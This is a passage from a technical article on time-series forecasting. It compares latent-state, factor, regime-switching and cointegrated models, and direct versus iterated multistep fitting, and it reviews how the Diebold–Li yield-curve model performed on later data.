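|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2), RMSE | 2.030 | 2.154 | 2.278 | 2.653 |
| Factor-augmented vector autoregression, RMSE | 0.709 | 1.353 | 1.828 | 2.607 |
| Its skill against the AR(2) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Dynamic factor model, RMSE | 2.257 | 2.214 | 2.255 | 2.333 |
| Its skill against the AR(2) | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The first model's skill shrinks with the horizon, as the argument about pooling predicts, but a skill of 0.88 for one-month inflation is suspiciously high. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri also put factors extracted in the same way, along with current inflation, into an ordinary regression. Its skill at one month was only about 0.19, so the factors alone can't explain the difference. A gap like this could arise if one model had more recent data than the other, which would be worth ruling out before treating the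 result as evidence about factors. The study also used revised data instead of the figures available at each forecast origin.

The dynamic factor model has the opposite profile, losing to the benchmark at one month and beating it at twelve. This resembles the pattern in bond yields, but the model's RMSE hardly changes with the horizon, while the benchmark's rises by almost a third. A forecast that stayed close to a constant would behave like this. The model gives last month's inflation little direct influence, which would explain why it does badly at one month, when recent inflation is most useful. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) addresses the same weakness. It adds a simple autoregression for the part of each series that the factors don't explain, which substantially improved a factor model's macroeconomic forecasts.

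Much of the reversal in the full sample comes from the turbulent years of 2022–2024, when the AR(2) benchmark failed at long range. Before 2019, the dynamic factor model's RMSE was 26 per cent below the AR(2)'s at one month and only 3 per cent below it at twelve, so its advantage shrank with the horizon. In 2022–2024, the model's RMSE was 66 per cent above the AR(2)'s at one month and 16 per cent below it at twelve, because it stayed at about 3.3 at every horizon while the AR(2)'s doubled from 2.0 to 4.0. Beating the AR(2) at twelve months did not require a latent state either, since the most accurate model at that horizon (with an RMSE of 2.070) was a regression on all the indicators that shrinks most of their coefficients towards zero.

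### Regime switches

In a hidden Markov model, knowing the current regime becomes less useful as the horizon lengthens, at a rate set by the switching probabilities. If each of two regimes has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another month, the weight on today's regime is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 at one month and 0.9¹², or 0.28, at twelve. If the regimes differ in their means, the forecast moves towards the overall mean at the same rate as an AR(1) forecast with φ = 0.9, and it improves relative to a no-change forecast in the same way.

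Many regime models distinguish calm periods from turbulent ones. Knowing that a market is turbulent widens the range of likely returns but gives little information about their direction, so it does little to reduce the MSE of a point forecast. It is useful for improving the probabilities that a model gives to different outcomes.

Rovirosa and Schmolze (2026), in *Inspectable Neural Markov Models for Non-Stationary Time Series*, tested this on ten US bank stocks from 1999 to 2023. They trained neural networks to give probabilities for returns over the next one, two, three and five trading days. One network used the volatility of the past 21 days as its state, another used the latest return, and a third had no state. They scored each network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. The volatility network beat the return network by 0.0095 nats at one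 day, 0.0079 at three and 0.0084 at five. A difference of 0.0095 nats means that the volatility network gave the actual outcome about 1 per cent more probability.

Rovirosa and Schmolze attribute the narrowing to news that arrives after the forecast origin, which the state cannot reflect. The explanation is reasonable but has little support in the results. The volatility network's advantage over the network with no state was 0.0083 nats at one day, 0.0099 at three and 0.0095 at five, so it was slightly larger at five days than at one. Five days is also a short time for a state that persists for weeks. The state was a volatility figure calculated directly from past returns, so the experiment does not test how well a model can infer a hidden regime.

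### Why a true long-run relation may not help at long range

Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without a stable average but some combination of them, such as their difference, keeps returning to a stable average. Economic theories suggest many such pairs, including income and consumption, and short-term and long-term interest rates. By the mid-1990s, economists widely believed that building a true relation of this kind into a model would improve its forecasts, especially at long horizons.

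Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that on the usual measure of accuracy, using the cointegrating relation between two series improves forecasts at short and moderate horizons, but the benefit vanishes at long ones. Today's gap between the series helps predict the near future because gaps tend to close. Far enough ahead, the best forecast of the gap is its average, regardless of its size today. Meanwhile, uncertainty about how far the two series will move together keeps growing.

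In their example, x is a random walk and y is x plus noise, and here both kinds of shock have a variance of 1. A forecaster who uses the relation can read x directly and forecast both series from it. A forecaster who treats each series separately has to filter the noise out of y's own history. The MSEs for y are

MSE(using the relation) = h + 1

MSE(y's history alone) = h + 1.618

The difference of 0.618 is the filtered uncertainty P from the noisy case above, with φ = 1. In this example the long-run relation acts as a better noise filter. It removes the same amount of error at every horizon, which is a smaller share of the total as the horizon lengthens. Ignoring the relation raises the MSE for y by 31 per cent at one month and by less than 5 per cent at twelve. Christoffersen and Diebold add the MSEs of the two series, and on that measure the increases are 21 per cent and 2.5 per cent.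 They prove that, for cointegrated series in general, the ratio of the summed MSEs without and with the relation tends to 1 as the horizon grows.

Earlier simulations seemed to show large gains from the cointegrated model at long range. Christoffersen and Diebold attribute this result to the benchmark in Engle and Yoo's 1987 study, a vector autoregression fitted to the levels of the series. In small samples, such a model underestimates persistence, as an estimated AR(1) does, and the resulting error grows with the horizon because the series have no average to return to. The cointegrated model avoided this error by treating the series as wandering, which a model can do without relating them to each other. Christoffersen and Diebold ran 4,000 simulations with 100 observations each and added a vector autoregression in the monthly changes, which treats the series as wandering but ignores the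 relation between them. At long horizons, it was as accurate as the cointegrated model.

The result also depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts of the gap itself have an MSE of 1 with the relation and 1.618 without it, at every horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold therefore propose measures that take into account how accurately the gap is forecast. Someone forecasting the spread between two interest rates should score the spread, because scoring each rate separately would hide most of the benefit.

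Christoffersen and Diebold's theorem describes a long-horizon limit, and a twelve-month horizon can fall far short of it. Suppose that the gap between y and x is an AR(1) with φ = 0.97 and a variance of 1, that x receives monthly shocks with a variance of 0.01, and that the forecaster sees both series. Using the relation between the series to forecast y then gives a skill, relative to a no-change forecast, of about 0.01 at one month, 0.13 at twelve months, 0.31 at five years and 0.23 at twenty years. The benefit grows for several years before it fades. A cointegrated model can therefore beat a no-change forecast at twelve months without contradicting the theorem, provided that the gap closes slowly.

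*Rethinking Portfolio Risk* (2025) offers some evidence from asset volatility, where a model with long-run relations between assets forecast better than the traditional covariance method at horizons of 5 to 30 minutes and 5 to 30 days. The model occasionally produced unstable forecasts. These became more common mainly at the longest horizons, where the study found simpler specifications were enough.

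### Latent states learned by neural networks

The states so far have come from models specified by hand. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to States*, use a neural network to learn the states, in a method they call LatentTSF. They train an autoencoder, a network that converts each time step's readings into a set of hidden values and back. They then freeze it and train an existing forecasting network to predict future hidden values, which the autoencoder converts into forecasts. They tested the method with six forecasting networks on six datasets covering electricity transformers, electricity use and road traffic, at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. They compared each result with that of the same forecasting network trained directly on the observations.

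LatentTSF lowered the average MSE in 35 of the 36 pairings of network and dataset. Yang and colleagues also say that its advantage generally grows with the horizon, but the percentage gain was larger at 720 steps than at 96 in only 19 pairings (counting one where LatentTSF made the forecasts worse, but by less at 720). On one set of hourly data from electrical transformers, the gain for the iTransformer network rose from 1 per cent at 96 steps to 17 per cent at 720. On the electricity-use data, the gain for DLinear, a simple linear network, fell from 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent. All six networks gained more at 720 steps on the first transformer dataset, but only one did on another.

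These figures are average errors over every step up to the horizon, not errors at the horizon itself. Yang and colleagues explain the long-range gains by saying that small errors compound when a network works directly with observations. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, because the networks forecast all the steps at once and do not feed one forecast into the next.

Another possible explanation is that LatentTSF filters out noise. If so, its lead should widen as the noise increases. In one experiment, random noise was added to the inputs from the first transformer dataset. At the highest noise level, LatentTSF's lead widened from 4.4 to 7.7 per cent with a network called PatchTST, but narrowed from 1.8 to 1.3 per cent with DLinear. Filtering may therefore be part of the explanation for some networks, but it does not account for the gains in general.

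## Fitting a model to one step or to the horizon of interest

The LatentTSF networks forecast every step at once, whereas the AR(1) in the earlier examples forecast twelve months ahead by applying a one-month model twelve times. Anyone forecasting more than one period ahead has to choose between these approaches, and the choice can change the horizon at which a crossover occurs or create a new one.

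### Two routes to the same date

The iterated method fits a one-step model and applies it h times. For an AR(1), the forecaster regresses each value on the one before it, which gives estimates of μ and φ, and then raises the estimate of φ to the power h:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = μ̂ + φ̂ʰ(yₜ − μ̂)

The direct method skips the months in between. The forecaster regresses the value h months ahead on today's value, with a new regression for each horizon:

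ŷₜ₊ₕ = âₕ + b̂ₕyₜ

If the series really is an AR(1), bₕ equals φʰ, and the two forecasts converge as data accumulate. The direct method converges more slowly. Ten years of monthly data contain 119 pairs of neighbouring months but only 108 pairs of months a year apart. Those 108 pairs also overlap, since two twelve-month periods that start a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so they contain much less information than 108 separate pairs would. To first order, the variance of b̂ₕ is

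[(1 + φ²)(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) − 2hφ²ʰ]/T

With φ = 0.97, T = 120 and h = 12, this comes to 0.046, compared with 0.036 for φ̂ʰ. To first order, estimating the mean adds the same error to both methods.

This small difference is enough to change an earlier result. In the example with 120 months of data, the iterated AR(1) overtook the no-change forecast between seven and eight months. The direct AR(1) does not overtake it until month 20, and at twelve months its MSE is still 0.5 per cent higher than the no-change forecast's. The formula ignores the lost pairs, so the real crossover would probably come even later.

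Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, prove a general version of this result for stable linear systems. When the forecaster observes the whole state, the iterated one-step model has the lowest error in large samples, and its advantage over the direct model grows with the horizon.

### How a wrong one-step model compounds its error

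The direct method is worth considering when the one-step model is wrong. For example, the noisy series from the previous section has a hidden AR(1) state (φ = 0.97 and a variance of 1) under noise with a variance of 0.05, but a forecaster who ignores the noise fits an AR(1) to the readings themselves.

The best multiplier for today's deviation from the mean is φʰ/1.05. Dividing by 1.05 corrects for the noise in today's reading, and this correction should be made only once. The one-month regression gives a multiplier of 0.97/1.05, or 0.924, so iterating it twelve times repeats the correction twelve times. The twelve-month forecast then keeps only 39 per cent of today's deviation instead of the correct 66 per cent. The table below assumes enough data to make estimation error negligible.

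| Horizon (months) | Direct multiplier | Iterated multiplier | Direct MSE | Iterated MSE | Latent-state MSE ÷ direct MSE | Latent-state MSE ÷ iterated MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.788 | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.949 | 0.925 |
| 6 | 0.793 | 0.622 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.972 | 0.901 |
| 12 | 0.661 | 0.386 | 0.592 | 0.671 | 0.987 | 0.871 |
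| 24 | 0.458 | 0.149 | 0.829 | 0.930 | 0.996 | 0.888 |

Iteration raises the MSE by 13 per cent at twelve months but by only 2 per cent at five years, because by then both forecasts are close to the mean.

A one-step fit can also overstate persistence. Somalwar and colleagues give an example with two state variables, where the forecaster sees only a noisy reading of the first. Deviations in the true system eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a step, but the one-step regression has a coefficient of 0.99, so its iterated forecasts return to the mean far too slowly. The second variable keeps pushing the first in the same direction, which makes neighbouring readings more alike than the system's real persistence would imply.

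Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, a survey of this literature, gives a formula for the damage two steps ahead. The same reasoning gives, for any horizon,

MSE(iterated)/MSE(direct) = 1 + (ρₕ − ρ₁ʰ)²/(1 − ρₕ²)

where ρₕ is the correlation between values h periods apart. The ratio is never below 1, so without estimation error the direct method cannot lose. The damage may still be slight. If each value is the latest shock plus a fraction of the previous one, an iterated AR(1) has an MSE at most about 6 per cent too high two steps ahead.

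With limited data, the direct method is often not worthwhile even when the model is wrong. Chevillon concludes that it helps mainly when the series is non-stationary, for example when its level has shifted, or when it has no stable average and the forecaster's model does not impose this. It also helps when the model omits negative correlation between successive errors. The noisy series above has such correlation, because noise that raises one month's reading is gone the next. In stationary series, according to Chevillon, any gains fade quickly as the horizon grows.

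### The test on 170 economic series

Theorists had tended to favour the direct method because they considered simple autoregressions unlikely to be correct. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared the two methods on 170 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002. The forecasts were for 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, starting in 1979 for most series, and every model was re-estimated at each forecast origin. The autoregressions used four lags, twelve lags, or a number chosen by the AIC or BIC criterion. The table gives the direct method's MSE divided by the iterated method's, averaged over the series.

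| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| The other 135 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| The other 135 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

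The iterated method generally won, and its lead grew with the horizon. When Marcellino and colleagues ranked all eight combinations of method and lag choice for each series, an iterated forecast came first for about 70 per cent of series at three months and 81 per cent at twenty-four. Forecasts from pairs of series gave similar results. In these data, the direct method's extra variance was a bigger problem than the errors that accumulate through iteration. The direct method's relative performance improved slightly in the second half of the test period, when there were more data to estimate from, as we would expect if variance were the problem. Error accumulation is the usual worry about iteration, and *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) gives it as the reason neural forecasters avoid iterating at long horizons.

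Prices, wages and money are the exception, but only when the models have few lags. At twelve months, the direct method's MSE was 13 per cent lower than the iterated method's with four lags, but no lower with twelve. Marcellino and colleagues examined eight price and wage series where direct forecasts had helped most. In all of them, part of each month's surprise in inflation tended to reverse the following month, as it would if inflation were a slowly moving state observed with noise. Twelve lags let an ordinary autoregression average out much of that noise, as a filter would. The direct method's success with four lags was therefore a sign that the one-step model had too few lags, and adding lags worked better than switching methods. Going from four lags to twelve lowered the iterated method's average MSE by 15 per cent at three months and 20 per cent at twelve, while switching to direct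 forecasts with four lags lowered it by only 4 and 13 per cent.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a compatible conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are misspecified.

### Multistep losses

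A third approach keeps a single one-step model but chooses its parameters to minimise errors further ahead. For an AR(1) with a mean of zero, the forecaster picks the φ that minimises the sum of (yₜ₊ₕ − φʰyₜ)² over the sample. In the noisy example, minimising twelve-month errors gives φ = 0.966, compared with 0.924 from the ordinary one-step fit. The twelve-month forecast is then the same as the direct forecast, but the one-month MSE is 1.2 per cent higher than with the ordinary fit.

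With one coefficient and one target horizon, this approach adds nothing to the direct method. When the loss covers several horizons, the fit becomes a compromise because the same φ is used for all of them. Somalwar and colleagues prove that when the whole state is observed, a one-step model trained on the total error over all steps has an estimation error at least as large as the ordinary one-step model's and no larger than the direct model's. When the state is only partly observed, the error that remains even with unlimited data follows the reverse order. Simulations of a nonlinear system gave the same rankings. All of their models forecast from the latest reading alone, so the results do not show how much a filter or a few more lags would have helped the one-step model.

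The choice of loss also affects how quickly a model reacts to new data. Svetunkov (2026), in *smooth in python*, explains that multistep losses shrink the parameters of exponential smoothing towards zero, so the forecasts respond less to each new reading. The shrinkage is stronger at longer horizons and weaker in larger samples, and it can be excessive in small ones. Svetunkov suggests adding up the logarithms of the MSEs across horizons, so that the large long-range errors do not dominate.

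Chevillon describes an extreme case from work by Tiao and Xu, who fitted exponential smoothing to a standard test series separately for each horizon. Exponential smoothing normally forecasts no change from a smoothed level, but from fifteen steps ahead the best weight on new readings was zero, so the forecast became the sample average. At longer horizons, the ordinary version, fitted one step ahead, had an average squared error roughly 30 to 60 per cent higher.

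In one experiment, changing only the fitting method produced a crossover. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) trained seasonal autoregressive models on hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using a score that covers many horizons and penalises large revisions to earlier forecasts. Compared with the same kind of model fitted by maximum likelihood, these models had an MSE that was 3.9 per cent higher one step ahead but lower from the third step on. The largest improvement, about 6 per cent, came at steps nine to twelve. The penalty on revisions may account for some of this.

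Forecasters can also use the data to choose the fitting method. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, derive a criterion for choosing the method, the number of lags and the amount of shrinkage (how far the estimates move towards preset values) at each horizon. In their simulations, this did only slightly worse than using one model throughout when that model was correct, and much better when it was not. Choosing the lags and shrinkage well often narrowed the gap between iterated and direct forecasts.

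### What a fair comparison requires

If a researcher fits a complex model directly at each horizon but iterates the benchmark, the model could gain an advantage from the fitting method alone. In the four-lag results for prices, wages and money, switching from iterated to direct fitting lowered the MSE by an average of 4 per cent at three months and 13 per cent at twelve, with the same lags of the same series.

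The opposite mismatch, iterating the model and fitting the benchmark directly, can make the model look better at long range than it is. Across all 170 series, the direct twelve-lag autoregression had an MSE 1 per cent higher than the iterated version at three months and 10 per cent higher at twenty-four months. A researcher who used the iterated version as the model and the direct version as the benchmark would therefore find little difference at short range and a clear advantage for the model at long range, even though neither version has a latent state.

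Using the same method for both models does not always solve the problem. In the noisy example, the latent-state model has the right dynamics, so iterating it does no harm, but iterating the AR(1) compounds its error. The latent-state model's lead over the iterated AR(1) grows from about 10 per cent at one month to 13 per cent at twelve, while its lead over the direct AR(1) shrinks to 1 per cent. A long-horizon win is more convincing if the model beats the benchmark fitted both ways, with enough lags to make the comparison fair.

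The no-change forecast has no parameters to fit, but how the model compared with it is fitted still matters, as the delay from about eight months to twenty showed. Diebold and Li fitted all their estimated models directly, which avoided a mismatch among them.

Giving the direct and iterated models the same number of lags may not be fair either. González-Casasús and Schorfheide cite a result by Ludwig that a direct regression is equivalent to iterating progressively larger one-step models. A direct model with four lags is therefore more flexible than an iterated one with four lags, and Ludwig argues for matching the models by size instead.

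## Bond yields: the clearest case and its later failure

Diebold and Li's yield model has become a standard benchmark for yield forecasts. Other researchers have tested it on more than two additional decades of data, mostly with much worse results.

### A yield curve in three numbers

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays it, and its maturity is the time left until then. The yield curve plots the yields of a government's bonds on a single date against their maturities. It usually slopes upwards, with higher yields on ten-year bonds than on three-month ones, but it sometimes slopes downwards or has a hump in the middle.

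Diebold and Li describe the whole curve with a formula that Nelson and Siegel published in 1987. With τ for maturity in months, the yield is

y(τ) = β₁ + β₂·(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) + β₃·[(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) − e^(−λτ)]

The three βs are the latent factors, which change from month to month. The expressions that multiply them, known as loadings, depend only on maturity and on λ. With Diebold and Li's λ of 0.0609, the loadings are:

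| Maturity | Loading on β₁ (level) | Loading on β₂ (slope) | Loading on β₃ (curvature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A rise in β₁ lifts every yield equally, so it raises the level of the curve. A change in β₂ moves short yields much more than long ones, so it changes the slope (a negative β₂ makes the curve slope upwards). A rise in β₃ lifts medium maturities most, which makes the curve more humped. From 1985 to 2000 the three factors averaged 7.58, −2.10 and −0.16. Those values give a three-month yield of 5.65 per cent and a ten-year yield of 7.27 per cent, both within 0.02 percentage points of the actual averages.

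The value of λ determines the maturity at which the loading on curvature peaks. Other researchers usually put the peak at two or three years, so Diebold and Li took the midpoint, 30 months, and fixed λ to match. With λ fixed, the loadings are known, and an ordinary regression of one month's yields on them gives that month's three factors.

### From factors back to yields

To forecast the factors, Diebold and Li regressed each one's value h months ahead on its present value, which is a direct AR(1):

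forecast of βᵢ at t + h = cᵢ + γᵢ·βᵢ,ₜ

They then put the three forecasts back into the Nelson–Siegel formula, which gives a forecast for every maturity at once.

Over the whole sample, the level factor had a correlation of 0.51 with its own value twelve months later, so if the level is now one point below its average, the model forecasts that it will be about half a point below in a year. The correlations for slope and curvature were lower, at 0.45 and 0.35. The twelve-month forecasts therefore depend heavily on the factors returning to fixed averages, although Diebold and Li's tests suggested that the level and slope might be random walks, which have no fixed average.

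Diebold and Li calculated yields at 17 maturities using month-end prices of US Treasury bonds from 1985 to 2000. They made forecasts from 1994 onwards at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months, and reported results for five maturities. They scored the forecasts against actual yields rather than the smoothed curve, so any failure of the formula to fit the data counted against the model.

The competitors included three regressions that predict the change in a yield from the shape of today's curve. One uses the curve's slope, and the other two use forward rates, the interest rates on future loans that today's bond prices imply. The competitors also included an AR(1) for each yield and two vector autoregressions for the five yields together, one in levels and one in monthly changes. At twelve months, Diebold and Li added two models of cointegrated yields and one built on principal components, which are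 factors extracted statistically from the yields without a preset formula for their loadings. They also tried a version of their own model in which each factor depends on the past values of all three factors.

### A tie at one month and a win at twelve

The table compares the model's RMSE with that of the no-change forecast, in percentage points.

| Maturity | 1 month: model | 1 month: no change | 6 months: model | 6 months: no change | 12 months: model | 12 months: no change |
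|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.739 | 1.019 |
| 1 year | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.669 | 0.779 | 0.841 | 1.197 |
| 3 years | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.918 | 1.237 |
| 5 years | 0.292 | 0.276 | 0.777 | 0.861 | 0.978 | 1.191 |
| 10 years | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.981 | 1.052 |

At a one-month forecast horizon, the model's RMSE is about 2 per cent lower than the no-change forecast's for the two shortest maturities, about the same for three years, and 6 and 2 per cent higher for five and ten years. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the model tied with the benchmark. Its RMSE is 5 to 15 per cent lower than the benchmark's at a six-month horizon and 7 to 30 per cent lower at twelve months.

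Diebold and Li checked the one-month and twelve-month results with the Diebold–Mariano test, which measures whether the average loss differential is too far from zero to attribute to chance. At twelve months they ran ten tests, five against the no-change forecast and five against one of the forward-rate regressions. Seven significantly favoured their model, but only three of these were against no change, at maturities of three months, one year and three years. The significance level is 5 per cent in their text and 10 per cent in their table, which agree if the 5 per cent refers to a one-sided test. By the usual two-sided 5 per cent standard, five of the ten results are significant, including two against no change. The test period contains only about six separate twelve-month spans.

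### Where the gain came from

At the twelve-month horizon, Diebold and Li's model had a lower RMSE than every competitor at every maturity. However, most of its improvement over the no-change forecast did not require a latent state. For the three-year yield, an AR(1) fitted to each yield separately had a twelve-month RMSE of 1.002, compared with 0.918 for the model and 1.237 for the no-change forecast. In MSE, the AR(1) achieved 77 per cent of the model's gain over no change at that maturity, between 66 and 88 per cent at the three other maturities up to five years, and 32 per cent at ten years. Both the AR(1)s and the factor model forecast that yields will revert to a mean.

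Diebold and Li attribute the model's success to its restrictions, an idea they call the "shrinkage principle". They fixed the loadings, fixed λ, and let each factor depend only on its own past. The results strongly support the last restriction. When they let each factor depend on all three, the twelve-month RMSE for the three-year yield rose from 0.918 to 1.393, and the model did worse than the no-change forecast at every maturity. Both versions used the same latent factors, so latent factors alone were clearly not enough. Fixing the loadings seems to have mattered less, since a version with principal components had RMSEs 3 to 27 per cent higher than the Nelson–Siegel version but still beat the no-change forecast throughout.

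The period may also have helped. In an AR(1), the correlation between one year's change and the next year's is −(1 − φ¹²)/2, which is the true model's skill against no change with the sign reversed. The three-year yield's month-to-month correlation of 0.956 would imply a correlation of about −0.21 between yearly changes. The actual correlation, measured from no-change errors a year apart, was −0.42, so yearly changes reversed about twice as strongly as the monthly data would suggest. This explains much of the skill of 0.45, which had looked too large for ordinary reversion to a mean. With so few separate years, the stronger reversal could easily have been luck.

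One early sign of trouble was that the model's twelve-month forecasts of the ten-year yield were too high by 0.53 points on average, while the no-change forecasts were off by only 0.03. Yields had been falling since the early 1980s, and the model was probably pulling its forecasts up towards an average that included the higher yields of the 1980s.

### The same model on later data

The model's twelve-month advantage disappears when the evaluation keeps Diebold and Li's starting dates but runs to 2009. *Forecasting Interest Rates with Shifting Endpoints* (van Dijk, Koopman and colleagues, 2012) reports a twelve-month RMSE for the three-year yield of 1.35 for the model and 1.29 for the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast was also more accurate at the other four maturities, by 1 to 6 per cent. Van Dijk and colleagues iterated the AR(1)s for the factors instead of fitting them directly,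 which may explain some of the difference from the original study.

The worst results came after the financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve held short-term interest rates near zero. *Yield curve dynamics in low interest rate environments* (Wellmann and Trück, 2015) forecasts US yields from 2004 to 2013 with an expanding window that began in 1995. The table gives the RMSE of the Nelson–Siegel model with AR(1) factors, divided by the RMSE of the no-change forecast.

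| Period and horizon | 3-month yield | 1-year yield | 3-year yield | 5-year yield | 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008, 1 month | 1.26 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 2004–2008, 6 months | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 2004–2008, 12 months | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2009–2013, 1 month | 5.83 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| 2009–2013, 6 months | 9.19 | 5.87 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
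| 2009–2013, 12 months | 13.15 | 9.41 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 1.31 |
| 2004–2013, 12 months | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.31 |

Wellmann and Trück report that in the later years the no-change forecast was up to ten times more accurate than the model for short and medium maturities. At the shortest maturity the ratio reached 13. The pattern across horizons is the opposite of Diebold and Li's. For every maturity up to five years, the model does worst against the no-change forecast at the twelve-month horizon.

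The full-sample results in the last row show little of this. For the three-month yield, the twelve-month ratio is 13 in half the test period but 1.17 over the whole of it, because the RMSE depends on the absolute size of the errors. Rates fell suddenly during the crisis, which gave the no-change forecast an RMSE of 2.07 points for 2004–2008, compared with only 0.09 for 2009–2013. Its squared errors from the later period make up about 0.2 per cent of the total. A forecaster who looked only at the full-sample figure would conclude that the model was slightly worse than no change throughout.

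The ratio of 13 can also mislead, by making the model's errors seem larger than they were. The model's RMSE was about 1.2 points, down from 2.0 in the earlier period and about the same as its error for the ten-year yield. The ratio was high because short rates hardly moved, so the no-change forecast had become almost perfect at short maturities. Someone who needed to know the three-month yield only to within two points could have used the model without much harm, but would have gained nothing over the no-change forecast.

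### How an old average spoiled the forecasts

Wellmann and Trück attribute the failure to the models being fitted to data from years when rates were higher and moved more, which made them overstate future movements and possibly the level of short rates. This is the wrong-mean problem, in which the error from reverting to an outdated average grows with the horizon.

Suppose a yield stays at 0.1 per cent while an AR(1) with φ = 0.97 keeps forecasting a return to 3 per cent. The forecast is too high by 0.09 percentage points at one month, 0.48 at six months and 0.89 at twelve. The Nelson–Siegel model's RMSEs for the three-month yield in 2009–2013 were 0.24, 0.73 and 1.17 at the same horizons. They rise in much the same way but are higher throughout.

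Part of the excess probably comes from the shape of the curve. A no-change forecast starts from the actual yield, whereas the model starts from a fitted curve that does not pass exactly through it. In Diebold and Li's data, the curve typically missed the three-month yield by 0.08 points. That error would hardly have mattered in the 1990s, but it is twice the no-change forecast's one-month RMSE after 2009. The AR(1) on the three-month yield, which has no curve to fit, had a one-month RMSE only 11 per cent above that of no change. Its RMSE was 59 per cent above that of no change at six months and 2.5 times as high at twelve, as one would expect if the old mean were causing the errors.

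An average that is too high cannot explain all the forecast errors, because some forecasts were too low. Wellmann and Trück found that the Nelson–Siegel and principal-component models erred in opposite directions on short and medium yields, and that all the models sometimes forecast negative yields.

### Letting the average move

The simplest fix is to stop the level factor from returning to an average. In a 2011 working paper, Duffee concluded that the most important restriction on how yields change is that their first principal component, which is close to the level factor, follows a random walk. Duffee found no benefit from restricting how yields of different maturities relate on a given date, because the data already determine those relations very precisely. This fits the evidence that the dynamics of Diebold and Li's factors mattered more than their loadings.

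When the level follows a random walk, the model can still forecast that the slope and curvature will return to their averages. Short yields depend strongly on the slope, so their forecasts can differ from today's values. Ten-year yields have loadings of only 0.14 each on slope and curvature, so their forecast is close to no change. If all three factors follow random walks, the model forecasts no change in the entire fitted curve. Van Dijk and colleagues tried this, and the errors were almost the same as those from forecasting no change in each yield.

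Their preferred repair keeps reversion but lets the average move. The level factor now follows

β₁,ₜ₊₁ = μₜ₊₁ + φ(β₁,ₜ − μₜ) + shock

where μₜ is a linear function of trend inflation. Van Dijk and colleagues measured the trend either from surveys of expected inflation five to ten years ahead or by exponentially smoothing past inflation. To forecast, they held μ at its latest value. The reasoning is that lenders want higher interest rates when they expect more inflation, so the level to which yields return should fall as trend inflation falls. The next table gives RMSEs for 1994–2009, using smoothed past inflation.

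| Horizon and maturity | Fixed average (Diebold–Li) | No change | Average tied to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 3-month yield | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 6 months, 10-year yield | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 12 months, 3-month yield | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 12 months, 10-year yield | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 24 months, 3-month yield | 2.27 | 2.42 | 2.07 |
| 24 months, 10-year yield | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

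Using the moving average changes the model's twelve-month forecast of the ten-year yield from 7 per cent worse than a no-change forecast to 23 per cent better. The advantage is larger for long yields, which depend almost entirely on the level factor. At six months, the model's forecast of the three-month yield is still worse than the no-change forecast, even with the moving average.

Letting the average move was not enough on its own. When van Dijk and colleagues calculated it by smoothing the level factor's own past, the twelve-month RMSE for the ten-year yield was 0.90, slightly worse than a no-change forecast. When they took it from surveys of expected thirty-year yields, the RMSE was 0.97, worse than with a fixed average. Calculating it from inflation worked much better, but their test ended in 2009 and covered only the beginning of the years of near-zero interest rates.

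### Macroeconomic variables and combinations

Forecasters have added inflation and many other economic series to yield models. Kang (2026), in *Yield Curve Prediction with Machine Learning*, describes an earlier comparison by De Pooter, Ravazzolo and van Dijk in which autoregressions with macroeconomic factors did best at one and three months, and vector autoregressions with these factors did best at six and twelve. The Nelson–Siegel models did poorly at all horizons, with or without the factors.

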